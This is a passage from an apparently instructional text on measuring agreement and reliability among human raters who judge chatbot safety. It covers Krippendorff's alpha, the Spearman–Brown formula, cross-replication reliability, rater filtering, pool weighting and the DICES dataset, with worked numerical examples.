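These figures assume that slips are independent, but real slips may not be. A rater who misreads a conversation may wrongly click "yes" on several questions, in which case the same number of slips spoils fewer items. Evaluators can protect against stray clicks by showing raters the combined verdict and asking them to confirm it.

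The order of the questions or options may matter too. *Annotation Sensitivity* offers two explanations for an effect of layout in its data. The hate speech button may have attracted clicks because it came first in the list, or seeing "hate speech" and "offensive language" side by side may have made raters dwell on the difference between them. None of the five layouts reversed the buttons, so the study could not determine which explanation was right.

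### How people use a rating scale

Scales let raters express degrees of harm, but people use them differently. On a scale from 0 to 4, two raters who are equally worried about the chilli answer could give it a 2 and a 4, because one of them reserves 4 for murder. Some people use only the ends of a scale, and others stay near the middle.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of *responsiveness*, meaning how well the scores of a rater or group follow the severity of the harm. Nobody can observe severity directly, so the measures compare the scores with reference labels that mark each item as safe or unsafe. These labels can come from trained raters who follow guidelines, or from the rest of the crowd.

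*Monotonic precision area* measures whether a higher score reliably means a more serious item. Let p(s) be the share of the items with score s that the reference calls unsafe. For every score s and every lower score i, calculate

p(s) − (the highest p at any score from 0 to i)

and add up the results. Dividing by the largest possible total, which is 6 on a scale from 0 to 4, gives a number up to 1, and negative totals count as 0. Raters do well if p rises from one score to the next and lose credit if it falls.

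*Weighted recall area* measures how well a rater separates unsafe items from safe ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben each rate 20 items and give each score to four of them. The percentages are the share of items at each score that are unsafe according to the reference.

| Rater | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Monotonic precision area | Weighted recall area |
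|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Ben | 0% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The items Ben rates 2 are more serious than the items he rates 3. This greatly lowers his monotonic precision area but only slightly lowers his weighted recall area, because he still separates most unsafe items from most safe ones.

Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to the images that Rastogi and colleagues had collected ratings for. With trained raters as the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision area, but their weighted recall area was similar to that of other groups. They distinguished unsafe images from safe ones about as well as other groups did, but the steps between their scores matched the guidelines less closely. With the rest of the crowd as the reference, Black groups had the lowest values on both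 measures. How responsive a group appears can therefore depend on which raters serve as the reference. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's judgment may not capture severity as historically marginalised groups see it.

They also found differences in a second dataset, which contains 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. Groups for whom religion was important had lower monotonic precision area, while groups aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined. In both datasets, standard statistics such as Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, closely followed weighted recall area but reflected little of the variation in monotonic precision area.

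Careless clicking, an unusual way of using the scale and a considered disagreement with the reference can all produce a low value, so Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups. They recommend picking the most responsive raters within each group, but this could also remove the members whose views differ most from the reference.

### Quality filters and whom they remove

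Evaluators usually try to find bad raters and discard their answers. A common method is to remove people who often disagree with the other raters, but this can remove good raters.

Filtering raters by their raw agreement with the majority can remove careful raters before careless ones. Suppose the majority calls 65 of 100 conversations safe and 35 unsafe. A rater who clicks "safe" every time without reading agrees with the majority on 65. A careful rater with stricter standards, who calls the same 35 unsafe plus another 40, agrees on only 60.

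In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how often filters make this kind of mistake. They used part of DICES and a survey of 207 MTurk workers, because the original researchers had already identified the bad raters in both. They scored the raters in three ways and removed the lowest scorers. The first was a rater's average agreement with each of the other raters, corrected for chance. The second was Aroyo and Welty's CrowdTruth, which gives less weight to disagreement on ambiguous items. The third was MACE, a statistical model that assumes a rater either gives the one correct answer or is spamming.

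On the MTurk survey, no method of identifying bad raters was more accurate than keeping everyone. On DICES, MACE and chance-corrected agreement did slightly better than keeping everyone, especially when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters. CrowdTruth did worse than keeping everyone. As the filters removed more raters, the remaining ratings generally became less varied, and their average eventually moved away from that of the genuine raters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters.

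They also found that most bad raters gave answers much like everyone else's, and that those who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than click at random. The second finding is partly circular for DICES, since giving every conversation the same label was one of the reasons for flagging a rater. It still shows a weakness of agreement filters, because somebody who always clicks "safe" will look reliable if most items are safe.

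Agreement filters can work in extreme cases. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) applied CrowdTruth to toxicity ratings and checked 60 workers with very high or very low scores by hand. The low scorers had labeled at random, while the high scorers' labels were mostly valid. This fits the advice to remove only a few people, but it gives little evidence about the raters in between, who are more likely to include careful dissenters.

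It is safer to filter raters by how they work than by whether they agree with others. Aroyo and colleagues calculated how often each DICES rater took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time of 120 seconds per conversation. A minimum time like this catches people who don't read, whatever their opinions, but it can also penalise fast readers. It misses people who leave the page open while doing something else, and it may miss those who use chatbots. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant.

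Evaluators can catch raters who always click the same answer by looking for identical answers, and raters who click at random by repeating a few items to see whether their answers change. Each check misses the other kind of rater, so the two work best together. Neither depends on the majority's opinion. But if a set contains mostly mild items, a tolerant rater might honestly call all of them safe, so evaluators should include some plainly dangerous items before treating identical answers as a sign of carelessness.

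Attention checks are items with an obvious answer, such as an instruction to select "disagree". Chatbots pass these easily, and careful people sometimes fail them. Open-ended questions can be better at revealing chatbot use. When Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball, 80.4% of suspected AI users described it as a sphere or spherical, while 68.6% of the others wrote "round" or "circle". This difference may disappear as chatbots change.

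Schroeder and colleagues built their comprehension checks from labels on which nearly all earlier raters had agreed. In a safety task, a rater with an unusual but sincere view of harm could fail such a check. A factual question, such as whether the chatbot's reply mentions chilli, avoids this problem, but a rater can answer it correctly and still judge the harm carelessly.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect labels copied from a chatbot using raters' answers alone. The evaluator has a language model label the items, then groups them by the model's label. Within a group, a rater gains points for agreeing with another rater about the same item, and loses points when her answer to one item matches the other rater's answer to a different item. A rater who copies the model gives the same answer throughout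 the group, so her gains and losses cancel out and she scores about zero. The method did well against simulated cheaters. But an honest rater who happened to agree with the model on everything would also score about zero, and because the method treats raters as interchangeable, a rater who consistently held a minority view could lose points too.

Filters are hard to evaluate because researchers often lose or withhold the ratings they remove. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that were available, had enough ratings per item and still included raters known to be bad. One was DICES, whose published files include the 19 removed raters and mark them as unreliable, so other researchers can recalculate its results with and without the filter.

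## Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of rater pairs that gave the same answer. The chilli item had five raters, who form ten pairs. In three of these pairs both raters voted "unsafe", and in one pair both voted "safe", so raw agreement on the item is 40%. Averaging this figure over all items gives the raw agreement for a dataset.

However, raters can agree without reading anything. Suppose two raters click at random, choosing "safe" 95% of the time and "unsafe" 5% of the time. Both will click "safe" on about 90.25% of the items and "unsafe" on about 0.25%, so their raw agreement will be about 90.5%. If most items in a dataset are safe, high raw agreement may show little more than that the raters usually clicked "safe".

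### Krippendorff's alpha

*Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this by comparing the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Alpha is 1 if raters never disagree and 0 if they disagree as often as expected by chance. It can fall below 0 because of sampling error when there are few ratings, or because raters systematically give opposing ratings.

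For example, three raters judge four items as unsafe (U) or safe (S), and their votes are UUU, SSS, UUS and SSS. Each item has three pairs of raters, so there are twelve pairs in all. Two pairs disagree, both on the third item, so the observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 12, or about 0.167.

To find the expected disagreement, put all twelve votes in a bag, five U and seven S, and draw two without putting the first one back. The chance that they differ is

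(5/12 × 7/11) + (7/12 × 5/11) = 70/132 ≈ 0.530

so alpha is 1 − 0.167 ÷ 0.530, or about 0.69.

If the item that everyone called unsafe is replaced with one that everyone calls safe, the votes become SSS, SSS, UUS and SSS. Two of the twelve pairs of votes still disagree, so raw agreement is still 83%. But the pooled votes are now two U and ten S, so the expected disagreement falls to 40/132, or about 0.303, and alpha falls to about 0.45.

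Alpha can be much lower when harms are rare. If three people each rate the same 1,000 items and only one of their 3,000 votes is "unsafe", more than 99.9% of pairs of ratings on the same item agree, yet alpha is 0. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) notes that critics call this the "kappa paradox", after Cohen's kappa, a similar coefficient for two raters.

The paradox arises partly because alpha and raw agreement measure different things. Alpha measures how well raters tell items apart, and a single stray vote is no evidence that they can. It suits anyone who relies on the raters to catch a rare harm. Raw agreement is enough for someone who only wants to know how often two raters would label the same item differently. It is best to report both, along with the share of "unsafe" votes.

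Even moderate agreement can be close to chance when raters have only two answers to choose from. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people sort ten items into two categories and agree on six. Chance alone would produce about 56% agreement, so alpha is only 0.095.

In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (2007), Hayes and Krippendorff recommend Krippendorff's alpha as the standard measure because it works with any number of raters, several kinds of scale and missing ratings. Missing ratings are normal in crowd work, where most people rate only some of the items. Alpha is calculated from pairs of ratings of the same item, so items with only one rating are left out.

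Alpha can be much lower than other measures of agreement. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) found values around 0.2 for groups of raters in the DICES data, while the share of raters who chose the most popular answer was much higher. They suspect that alpha overcorrects for the imbalance in the data, which had about two "safe" ratings for every "unsafe" one. But with only two possible answers, the most popular one always gets at least half the votes, even if raters answer at random. Leaving "unsure" answers aside, an alpha of 0.2 at that ratio means that pairs of raters agree about 64% of the time, only modestly more than the 56% expected by chance.

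### How the items and the scale change alpha

Alpha depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters. Suppose every rater calls a harmful answer unsafe 90% of the time and a harmless answer unsafe 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows the results when these raters judge three large sets of answers.

| Share of harmful answers | Raw agreement | Share of "unsafe" votes | Alpha |
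|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 82% | 18% | 0.39 |
| 1% | 82% | 11% | 0.07 |

The raters are equally good in all three rows. Developers choose the mix of safe and unsafe conversations when they build a dataset. For the smaller DICES collection, Aroyo and colleagues drew half of the 350 conversations from those already labelled safe and half from those already labelled unsafe. The mix in a well-behaved commercial chatbot's answers would be much closer to the bottom row, so comparing the two alphas would not show that the DICES raters were better.

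Choosing items that people disagree about also lowers alpha. Rastogi and colleagues selected their 1,000 images from a larger collection in which each image already had six judgments, one from the person who had submitted it as unsafe and five from policy raters. For each combination of topic and type of harm, they took images with a 3-to-3 split first and unanimous ones last. The new raters' alpha on these images was 0.24. These raters would probably have agreed more on a random sample from the collection.

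If every item splits the raters evenly, alpha is about 0, even if they all read carefully and would give the same answers again. A low alpha therefore doesn't by itself show that raters were careless.

Alpha also depends on how evaluators treat the rating scale. In its general form, the observed and expected disagreements are average distances between pairs of ratings. If evaluators treat the ratings as unordered categories, every mismatch has a distance of 1, so a 2 and a 3 for the chilli answer on a scale from 0 to 4 count as much as a 0 and a 4. If they treat the ratings as evenly spaced scores, the distance is the squared difference, which is 1 for the first pair and 16 for the second.

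Krippendorff applies several such distances to one set of ratings by four people on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are ranks and 0.849 if they are evenly spaced scores. It rises because most of the mismatches were between neighbouring values, which count for less when the distance between values matters. If the raters had mostly confused 1 with 5, alpha would have been lower for ranks and scores than for unordered categories.

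Reducing a rating scale to two labels also changes the measured agreement. In a dataset of offensive social media posts, Prabhakaran and colleagues count a score of 3 or more out of 5 as offensive. Ratings of 2 and 3 for the same post then count as complete disagreement, while ratings of 3 and 5 count as agreement.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Many researchers judge alpha or kappa against a fixed cut-off. According to Wong and colleagues, journals typically expect at least 0.6. On a widely used scale published by Landis and Koch in 1977, values up to 0.20 count as "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 as "fair", up to 0.60 as "moderate", up to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect". On this scale, raters in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues reached "slight" agreement when they gave their own views and "substantial" agreement when they followed detailed guidelines.

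*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the stricter cut-off of 0.8 to a 1980 book in which Krippendorff commented on practice in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts. He observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when the coding's reliability is below 0.8. Computational linguists later treated 0.8 as a general guarantee of quality and 0.67 as tolerable, although they mostly used their data to train classifiers rather than to study such correlations. They also tended to overlook Krippendorff's condition that the disagreement must be random.

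Reidsma and Carletta ran a simulation to show why this condition matters. They generated 3,000 examples with known correct labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder who makes mistakes. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted examples and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones.

Random mistakes gave the network no pattern to learn, so it ignored them even when agreement between coders was very low, and it scored better against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. But when the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at lower levels of agreement its score against the corrupted labels was too high. If the real pattern in the data was weak, the score could be too high even at a kappa above 0.8.

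Safety raters could easily produce such a pattern, for example by calling threats safe whenever the wording is polite. Evaluators can look for one by counting how often each of two raters voted "unsafe" on the items where they disagree. If one rater did so on 18 out of 20, the two probably have different thresholds. Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether the two raters' labels are associated on the items they disagree about, but this doesn't help when there are only two labels, because the raters' answers on those items are always opposite.

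Wong and colleagues argue that fixed cut-offs are unsuitable for questions of opinion. In their view, the cut-offs suited a time when two graduate students with detailed guidelines coded a balanced set of texts. Crowd workers differ much more in culture and training, their tasks are often ambiguous, and the events that matter may be rare. Wong and colleagues cite agreement values between 0.2 and 0.4 for the toxicity of online discussions and between 0.3 and 0.5 for user preferences. They also complain that the strict cut-offs have led many researchers to stop reporting agreement.

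A minimum alpha can still be useful when raters apply a policy. If they judge a balanced set of items and alpha is 0.3, they are not applying the policy in the same way, and evaluators should find out why before using the labels. When raters give their personal views, a minimum alpha would reward evaluators for dropping contested items or recruiting like-minded people. But a low alpha does not prove that raters hold different opinions, because random clicking also lowers it.

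### The reliability of an average

*Reliability* is how consistent a measurement would be if it were repeated. Alpha normally describes the reliability of single ratings, but many datasets publish only an average or a majority vote for each item. Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue in *k-Rater Reliability* that people who use averages need to know how reliable those averages are, and that averages are more reliable than single ratings.

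An average is more reliable because the raters' individual deviations partly cancel out. Think of a score as the item's average in the whole rater pool plus one rater's deviation from it. Let V be the variance of the item averages and E the variance of the deviations. The reliability of a single rating is

r = V ÷ (V + E)

Averaging K ratings leaves V unchanged but divides E by K. Rewriting the result in terms of r gives the *Spearman–Brown formula*:

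reliability of an average of K ratings = K × r ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × r)

The table applies the formula to a single-rating reliability of 0.24, the value that Rastogi and colleagues reported for their images.

| Ratings per item (K) | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 13 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.89 |

The first few extra ratings raise reliability the most. Going from one rating to five adds 0.37, while going from 13 to 25 adds only 0.08.

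Wong and Paritosh tested the Spearman–Brown formula on a dataset of 353 word pairs, each scored by 13 people for similarity of meaning. They had crowd workers repeat the task twice, again with 13 ratings per pair. Single ratings from the two rounds had an alpha of 0.574, while the averages of 13 had an alpha of 0.940. The formula closely predicted the alpha for averages of every number of ratings up to 13, even when it used only two ratings per pair. Word similarity is much less contentious than safety, so the test confirms the arithmetic but does not show that safety raters behave the same way.

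The formula applies to averages of numerical scores. Strictly, it works only with a reliability measure called the intraclass correlation, so using it with an alpha, as in the table, is an approximation. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes. They suggest simulating a second round of ratings by drawing at random, with replacement, from each item's existing ratings. This method gave 0.943 for one of the repeated word-pair datasets, but it generally works better with 20 or more ratings per item, which few safety datasets have.

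Averaging makes the published scores more stable but doesn't make the raters agree any more. Wong and Paritosh therefore recommend reporting both figures, one for the rating process and one for the averages that people use. Readers who saw only the 0.89 for 25 raters would get the impression that people largely agreed about the images.

The Spearman–Brown formula also assumes that raters are interchangeable, meaning that replacing one with another wouldn't change the expected result. Suppose instead that a pool is evenly split into two camps, and that on some items everyone in one camp gives a 4 and everyone in the other gives a 0. If each panel is drawn at random from the whole pool, the average rating for these items still becomes more stable as panels get larger, but it settles at 2, a score that nobody gave.

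The assumption fails if the panels come from different camps. One recruitment platform might supply only people who give a 4, and another only people who give a 0. Adding raters then makes each panel's average more stable but doesn't bring the two averages closer. An evaluator who calculated reliability within one panel would find excellent agreement on these items and could not tell that the other camp existed.

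### Agreement between two pools

To find out whether agreement extends beyond one pool, evaluators can have another pool rate the same items. *Cross-replication reliability*, which Wong and colleagues introduced, measures agreement between the two. It has the same form as alpha, but every pair consists of one rater from each pool:

cross-replication reliability = 1 − (observed disagreement between pools ÷ expected disagreement between pools)

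The observed disagreement is the share of these pairs who disagree about the same item. The expected disagreement is the chance that two ratings differ when one is drawn at random from each pool, regardless of item. The calculation uses each pool's own overall share of "unsafe" votes, since one pool may be stricter than the other.

Wong and colleagues tried the measure on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur saw the same videos on the same platform. The table shows three of the emotions, with agreement within each city measured by Cohen's kappa.

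| Emotion | Cities compared | Agreement within each city | Agreement between the cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 |

Raters agreed about sadness almost as much with people in the other city as with people in their own. But on contentment, they agreed fairly well within each city and not at all between the two. Someone who had hired raters only in Kuala Lumpur would have seen a kappa of 0.64 and concluded that the labels were good. It is unclear from the numbers why the cities disagreed. People in the two cities may read faces differently or understand the word "contentment" differently.

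Awe is harder to interpret because raters agreed so little within each city that agreement between the cities could hardly be high. To allow for this, Wong and colleagues divide the cross-replication reliability by the square root of the product of the two within-pool reliabilities. The result is close to 1 if the second pool behaves like the first. It is −0.06 for contentment and 0.69 for awe, so the two cities rated awe fairly similarly despite the low agreement within each.

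The same method can check crowd workers against a small group of trusted raters who re-rate a random sample of the dataset, with at least two ratings per item. If the crowd workers agree with each other much more than the trusted raters do, they may have colluded or copied their answers from the same chatbot, or the guidelines may be so simple that they no longer fit the task. If agreement is similar within each group but low between the groups, the groups may be applying different standards.

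### The group association index

The two pools can also be parts of a single dataset, such as women and men, or raters under 30 and everyone else. Prabhakaran and colleagues use this to define the *group association index* (GAI):

GAI = agreement within a group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

In their main analysis, the group association index (GAI) is Krippendorff's alpha for the group divided by the group's cross-replication reliability with the other raters. A GAI of 1 means that group members agree with outsiders as much as with each other, and a higher value means that they agree more with each other. Rastogi and colleagues use the same index to compare groups of image raters.

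Suppose that two raters from group A and two from group B judge ten items.

| Items | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | U | U | U | U |
| 4 | U | U | S | S |
| 5 | U | S | U | S |
| 6 | S | U | S | U |
| 7 | S | S | U | U |
| 8 to 10 | S | S | S | S |

Within group A, the raters disagree on items 5 and 6, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. They cast ten "unsafe" and ten "safe" votes, which gives an expected disagreement of 2 × 10 × 10 ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.526. Alpha is therefore about 0.62.

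Pairing each rater in one group with each rater in the other gives four pairs per item, or 40 in total. All four pairs disagree on each of items 4 and 7, and two disagree on each of items 5 and 6, so 12 of the 40 pairs disagree, or 0.3. Each group votes "unsafe" half the time, so the expected disagreement is 0.5 and the cross-replication reliability is 1 − 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. Dividing 0.62 by 0.4 gives a GAI of about 1.55. Group B has the same GAI.

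The result comes from items 4 and 7, on which the groups take opposite sides. Items 5 and 6 divide both groups in the same way, so they add disagreement but no difference between the groups. If items 4 and 7 had also split each group evenly, alpha within each group would have been 0.24, the cross-replication reliability 0.6 and the GAI 0.4.

A GAI below 1 means a group's members agree with outsiders more than with each other. In the DICES data, for example, Asian women had an alpha of 0.073 among themselves and a cross-replication reliability of 0.134 with everyone else, which gives a GAI of 0.54. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that such a group contains subgroups who have more in common with raters outside the group.

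With small groups, a high or low GAI can easily arise by chance. To test for this, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the raters' demographic profiles, keeping their ratings the same, and recalculate the index each time. If random groups seldom produce a value as extreme as the real one, the result is statistically significant. Because testing many groups will produce a few significant results by chance, they also report which results remain significant after a correction for multiple tests.

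The GAI is a ratio, so readers need to see both numbers behind it. Its highest value in the data on offensive posts was about 2.2, for raters over 50 in a region centred on China. Alpha within this group was only 0.137, which was not significantly different from that of random groups. The index was high mainly because the group's agreement with everyone else was only 0.061. When agreement with outsiders is close to zero, a tiny change in it can double the index, and when it is slightly negative, the index becomes meaningless. For contentment, comparing Mexico City only with Kuala Lumpur would give about −13, even though the two cities clearly differ.

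### Raters who agree and are wrong

All these measures compare raters with each other, so none can reveal a mistake that all the raters make. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The thermometer is reliable because it is consistent, but it is not accurate. Ratings can likewise be reliable but have little *validity*, the extent to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure.

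Collecting more ratings averages out the differences between raters, but a belief they all share remains in the average. A second pool of raters helps only if its members do not share that belief.

Suppose the five raters who believe in putting butter on burns judge four answers, one of which recommends it. They all wrongly call that answer safe, and they all correctly call one of the others unsafe and two safe. Alpha is 1 because they agree on every answer.

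Suppose a nurse replaces one of the raters and votes "unsafe" on the butter advice but otherwise agrees with the others. Four of the ten pairs of raters now disagree about that answer, so the observed disagreement across the four answers is 0.1. With six "unsafe" and 14 "safe" votes, the expected disagreement is about 0.442, and alpha falls to 0.77. An evaluator who required an alpha of at least 0.8 would reject this panel but accept the original one, in which every rater was wrong about the butter advice.

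## Choosing a rater pool: balance, representation and expertise

Adding a nurse to the panel of people who believed in butter for burns lowered alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, even though the nurse was right. Agreement is therefore a poor guide to choosing raters. The right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to find out.

### Three pools for three questions

A *representative pool* contains groups in the same proportions as a given population, and its ratings show how that population would judge an item. The evaluator has to say which population, because a pool can represent American adults well but represent a chatbot's users or the people discussed in its answers badly.

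A *balanced pool* contains equal numbers from each chosen group, whatever their share of the population. It shows how each group judges an item and whether the groups differ. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a representative pool of 100 people would include about ten of its members, which is too few to learn much about the group.

For a *targeted pool*, the evaluator picks people for what they know or have at stake. In *DiaSafety-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar had three raters from Nigeria and three from India re-rate an English dialogue dataset that Western raters had labelled. Three raters from a country can point out offence that Western raters missed, but they can't show how many people in that country would be offended. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, checks its labels with ten raters per item who speak the item's language as their first or primary language.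 These raters compare the item with a written rule, so their command of the language matters more than their opinions. The red-teaming project STAR matches raters to the group that an attack targets.

The choice of pool can change a score even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that members of a group that makes up 10% of the population flag an item as unsafe 60% of the time, and that everyone else flags it 30% of the time. The share of "unsafe" votes is then

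representative pool: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 30% = 33%

balanced pool of the two groups: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%

and 60% in a pool that targets the small group. If five raters drawn at random from each pool vote on the item, the majority will call it unsafe about 20% of the time with the representative pool, 41% with the balanced pool and 68% with the targeted one.

The 45% doesn't describe the opinion of any actual population. It gives each group an equal say, which an evaluator could defend, but it also depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. Splitting the majority into two groups that both flag the item 30% of the time lowers the balanced score to 40%, and splitting it into nine equal groups brings the score back to 33%. A balanced pool is better for comparing groups than for producing one overall figure.

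### Reweighting and its price

An evaluator who has one kind of pool can estimate the score of another by giving some votes more weight. The weight of each vote is

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the pool

In the balanced pool, votes from the small group get a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, and all other votes get a weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. The weighted score is 33%, the same as in the representative pool.

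Weighting can also produce a balanced score from a representative pool, but the score then depends heavily on the few raters from the small group. If they make up ten of 100 raters, the evaluator has to give each of their votes five times its original weight. Those ten people then supply half the score, and if one of them changes their vote, the score moves by five percentage points instead of one.

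The table shows this loss of precision as a standard error, roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance in which raters are drawn. All figures are in percentage points and assume 100 raters who each judge the item once.

| Pool | Error in the representative score (33%) | Error in the balanced score (45%) | Error in the small group's own score (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
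| 10 from the small group, 90 others | 4.6 | 8.1 | 15.5 |
| 50 from the small group, 50 others | 5.9 | 4.7 | 6.9 |

An evaluator who wants both an overall score and a comparison of groups should usually recruit a balanced pool and weight the ratings to match the population. This makes the overall score slightly less precise but more than halves the error for the small group.

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the weights by copying ratings. In its example, half the population is type A and half is type B, but each tweet has six ratings from type A and three from type B. The weights are 0.75 for type A and 1.5 for type B. Only their ratio matters, so the paper multiplies both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2, and enters each type B rating twice.

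They tried this with simulated raters on 3,000 tweets, making type B more likely to find a tweet offensive. Classifiers trained on the lopsided ratings were worse at predicting what share of people would object to a tweet, and the error grew as the difference between the two types increased. Copying the type B ratings brought the error back to about the level of a representative pool. It made little difference to how well the classifiers predicted whether a tweet was "offensive" or "not offensive". For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, copying did not help overall, though it seemed to help on tweets the original raters had disagreed about.

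The simulation could not test the riskiest assumption, that the raters in the pool are typical of their group, because its type B raters were designed to be typical. In a real pool, crowd workers over 60 are probably more comfortable using the internet than other people their age. Counting their votes twice gives their age group its proper share of the score, but it also doubles the influence of whatever makes these workers unusual.

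### DICES

Much of the research on disagreement between safety raters uses the DICES dataset. Prabhakaran and colleagues, Fleisig and colleagues and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* all analysed it, and *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) still relies on it. Agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share many of the same raters and conversations.

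Aroyo and colleagues drew two collections of conversations from about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, a Google chatbot, over up to five turns.

| | Larger collection | Smaller collection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173 (93 in India, 80 in the United States) | 123, all in the United States |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123 |
| What each rater saw | Part of the collection | All of it |
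| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Raters flagged as unreliable | 13 | 19 |

The larger collection appears to contain the ratings from the two rounds held four months apart, since two rounds of 96 raters with 19 people in both would give its total of 173. Raters in both collections answered questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of company policy, such as promoting a brand. A conversation counts as unsafe if any answer is "yes", and as "unsure" if there is no "yes" but at least one "unsure".

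The plan for the smaller collection was a balanced pool of 120 people, with ten for each combination of three age bands (Gen Z, millennials, and Gen X or older) and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latinx and White). The 123 people who took part were not evenly split by age, with 56 from Gen Z, 36 millennials and 31 older raters. Sixteen identified as multiracial, a category the plan did not include.

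Removing the 19 unreliable raters also made the pool less balanced by gender. Fourteen of them were men and five were women, so the pool went from 62 women and 61 men to 57 women and 47 men. The filter removed six Black raters and no Latinx raters. Of the 104 people left, 49 were Gen Z, 28 were millennials and 27 were older. Evaluators who balance a pool should therefore check it again after filtering, or recruit a few spare people in each group. Later papers also count the DICES pool differently. *Annotation alignment* (2024), for example, reports 112 raters, so two results from "the DICES raters" may not describe the same people.

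The make-up of the rater pool could decide the label for some conversations. In one, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44% of White raters called this unsafe, compared with 59% of Asian, 70% of Latinx and 71% of Black raters. If the four groups had equal weight, 61% of the votes would be for "unsafe". In a pool that was 70% White and 10% each of the other groups, the share would be about 51%, and a small panel drawn from it might vote either way.

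Differences between groups of raters are easier to interpret when everyone rates the same items. If two groups have identical standards, but 20 of the 50 conversations shown to the first are harmful and only 10 of the 50 shown to the second, the first will flag 40% and the second 20%. An evaluator might then conclude that the first group is stricter. The smaller DICES collection avoids this problem because all its raters saw the same 350 conversations. Any difference between groups must come from the raters, though it could still be due to carelessness or luck in recruitment rather than to their views. Researchers can also draw small panels from the full set of votes to see how often five raters would have reached a different verdict from the full pool.

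The drawback is that rating all 350 conversations takes nearly 12 hours at the median pace of 120 seconds each, and much of the material is unpleasant. That limits how many conversations a project can include, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set might reveal patterns theirs could not.

As a compromise, Rastogi and colleagues had each rater judge only about 50 images. They shuffled the whole set and divided it among the 23 to 25 people in each of their 30 demographic groups, so every group covered every image. This permits fair comparisons of group averages, but each group usually contributes only one or two ratings per image, so a group's unusual result on one image may reflect one unusual rater.

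### Experts against the crowd

Each conversation in the smaller DICES collection also has a label from Google's trust and safety experts, who write guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. One expert chose the label and five others verified it. The table compares these labels with the majority vote of the 104 crowd raters.

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
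| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The experts and the crowd majority disagreed on 34% of the conversations (119). In 30% of all conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. The violation rate would be 24% based on the crowd's labels, compared with 50% based on the experts'.

The 34% disagreement rate is partly a product of the sample, because the experts rated half of the conversations unsafe. The crowd majority disagreed with the experts on about 60% of the conversations the experts rated unsafe and about 8% of those they rated safe. If these shares held in a sample where the experts rated only 10% unsafe, the crowd and the experts would disagree on about 13% of conversations, and the crowd would be stricter slightly more often than the experts (7.2% of conversations against 6%). So DICES does not show that crowds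 are more lenient than experts in every sample.

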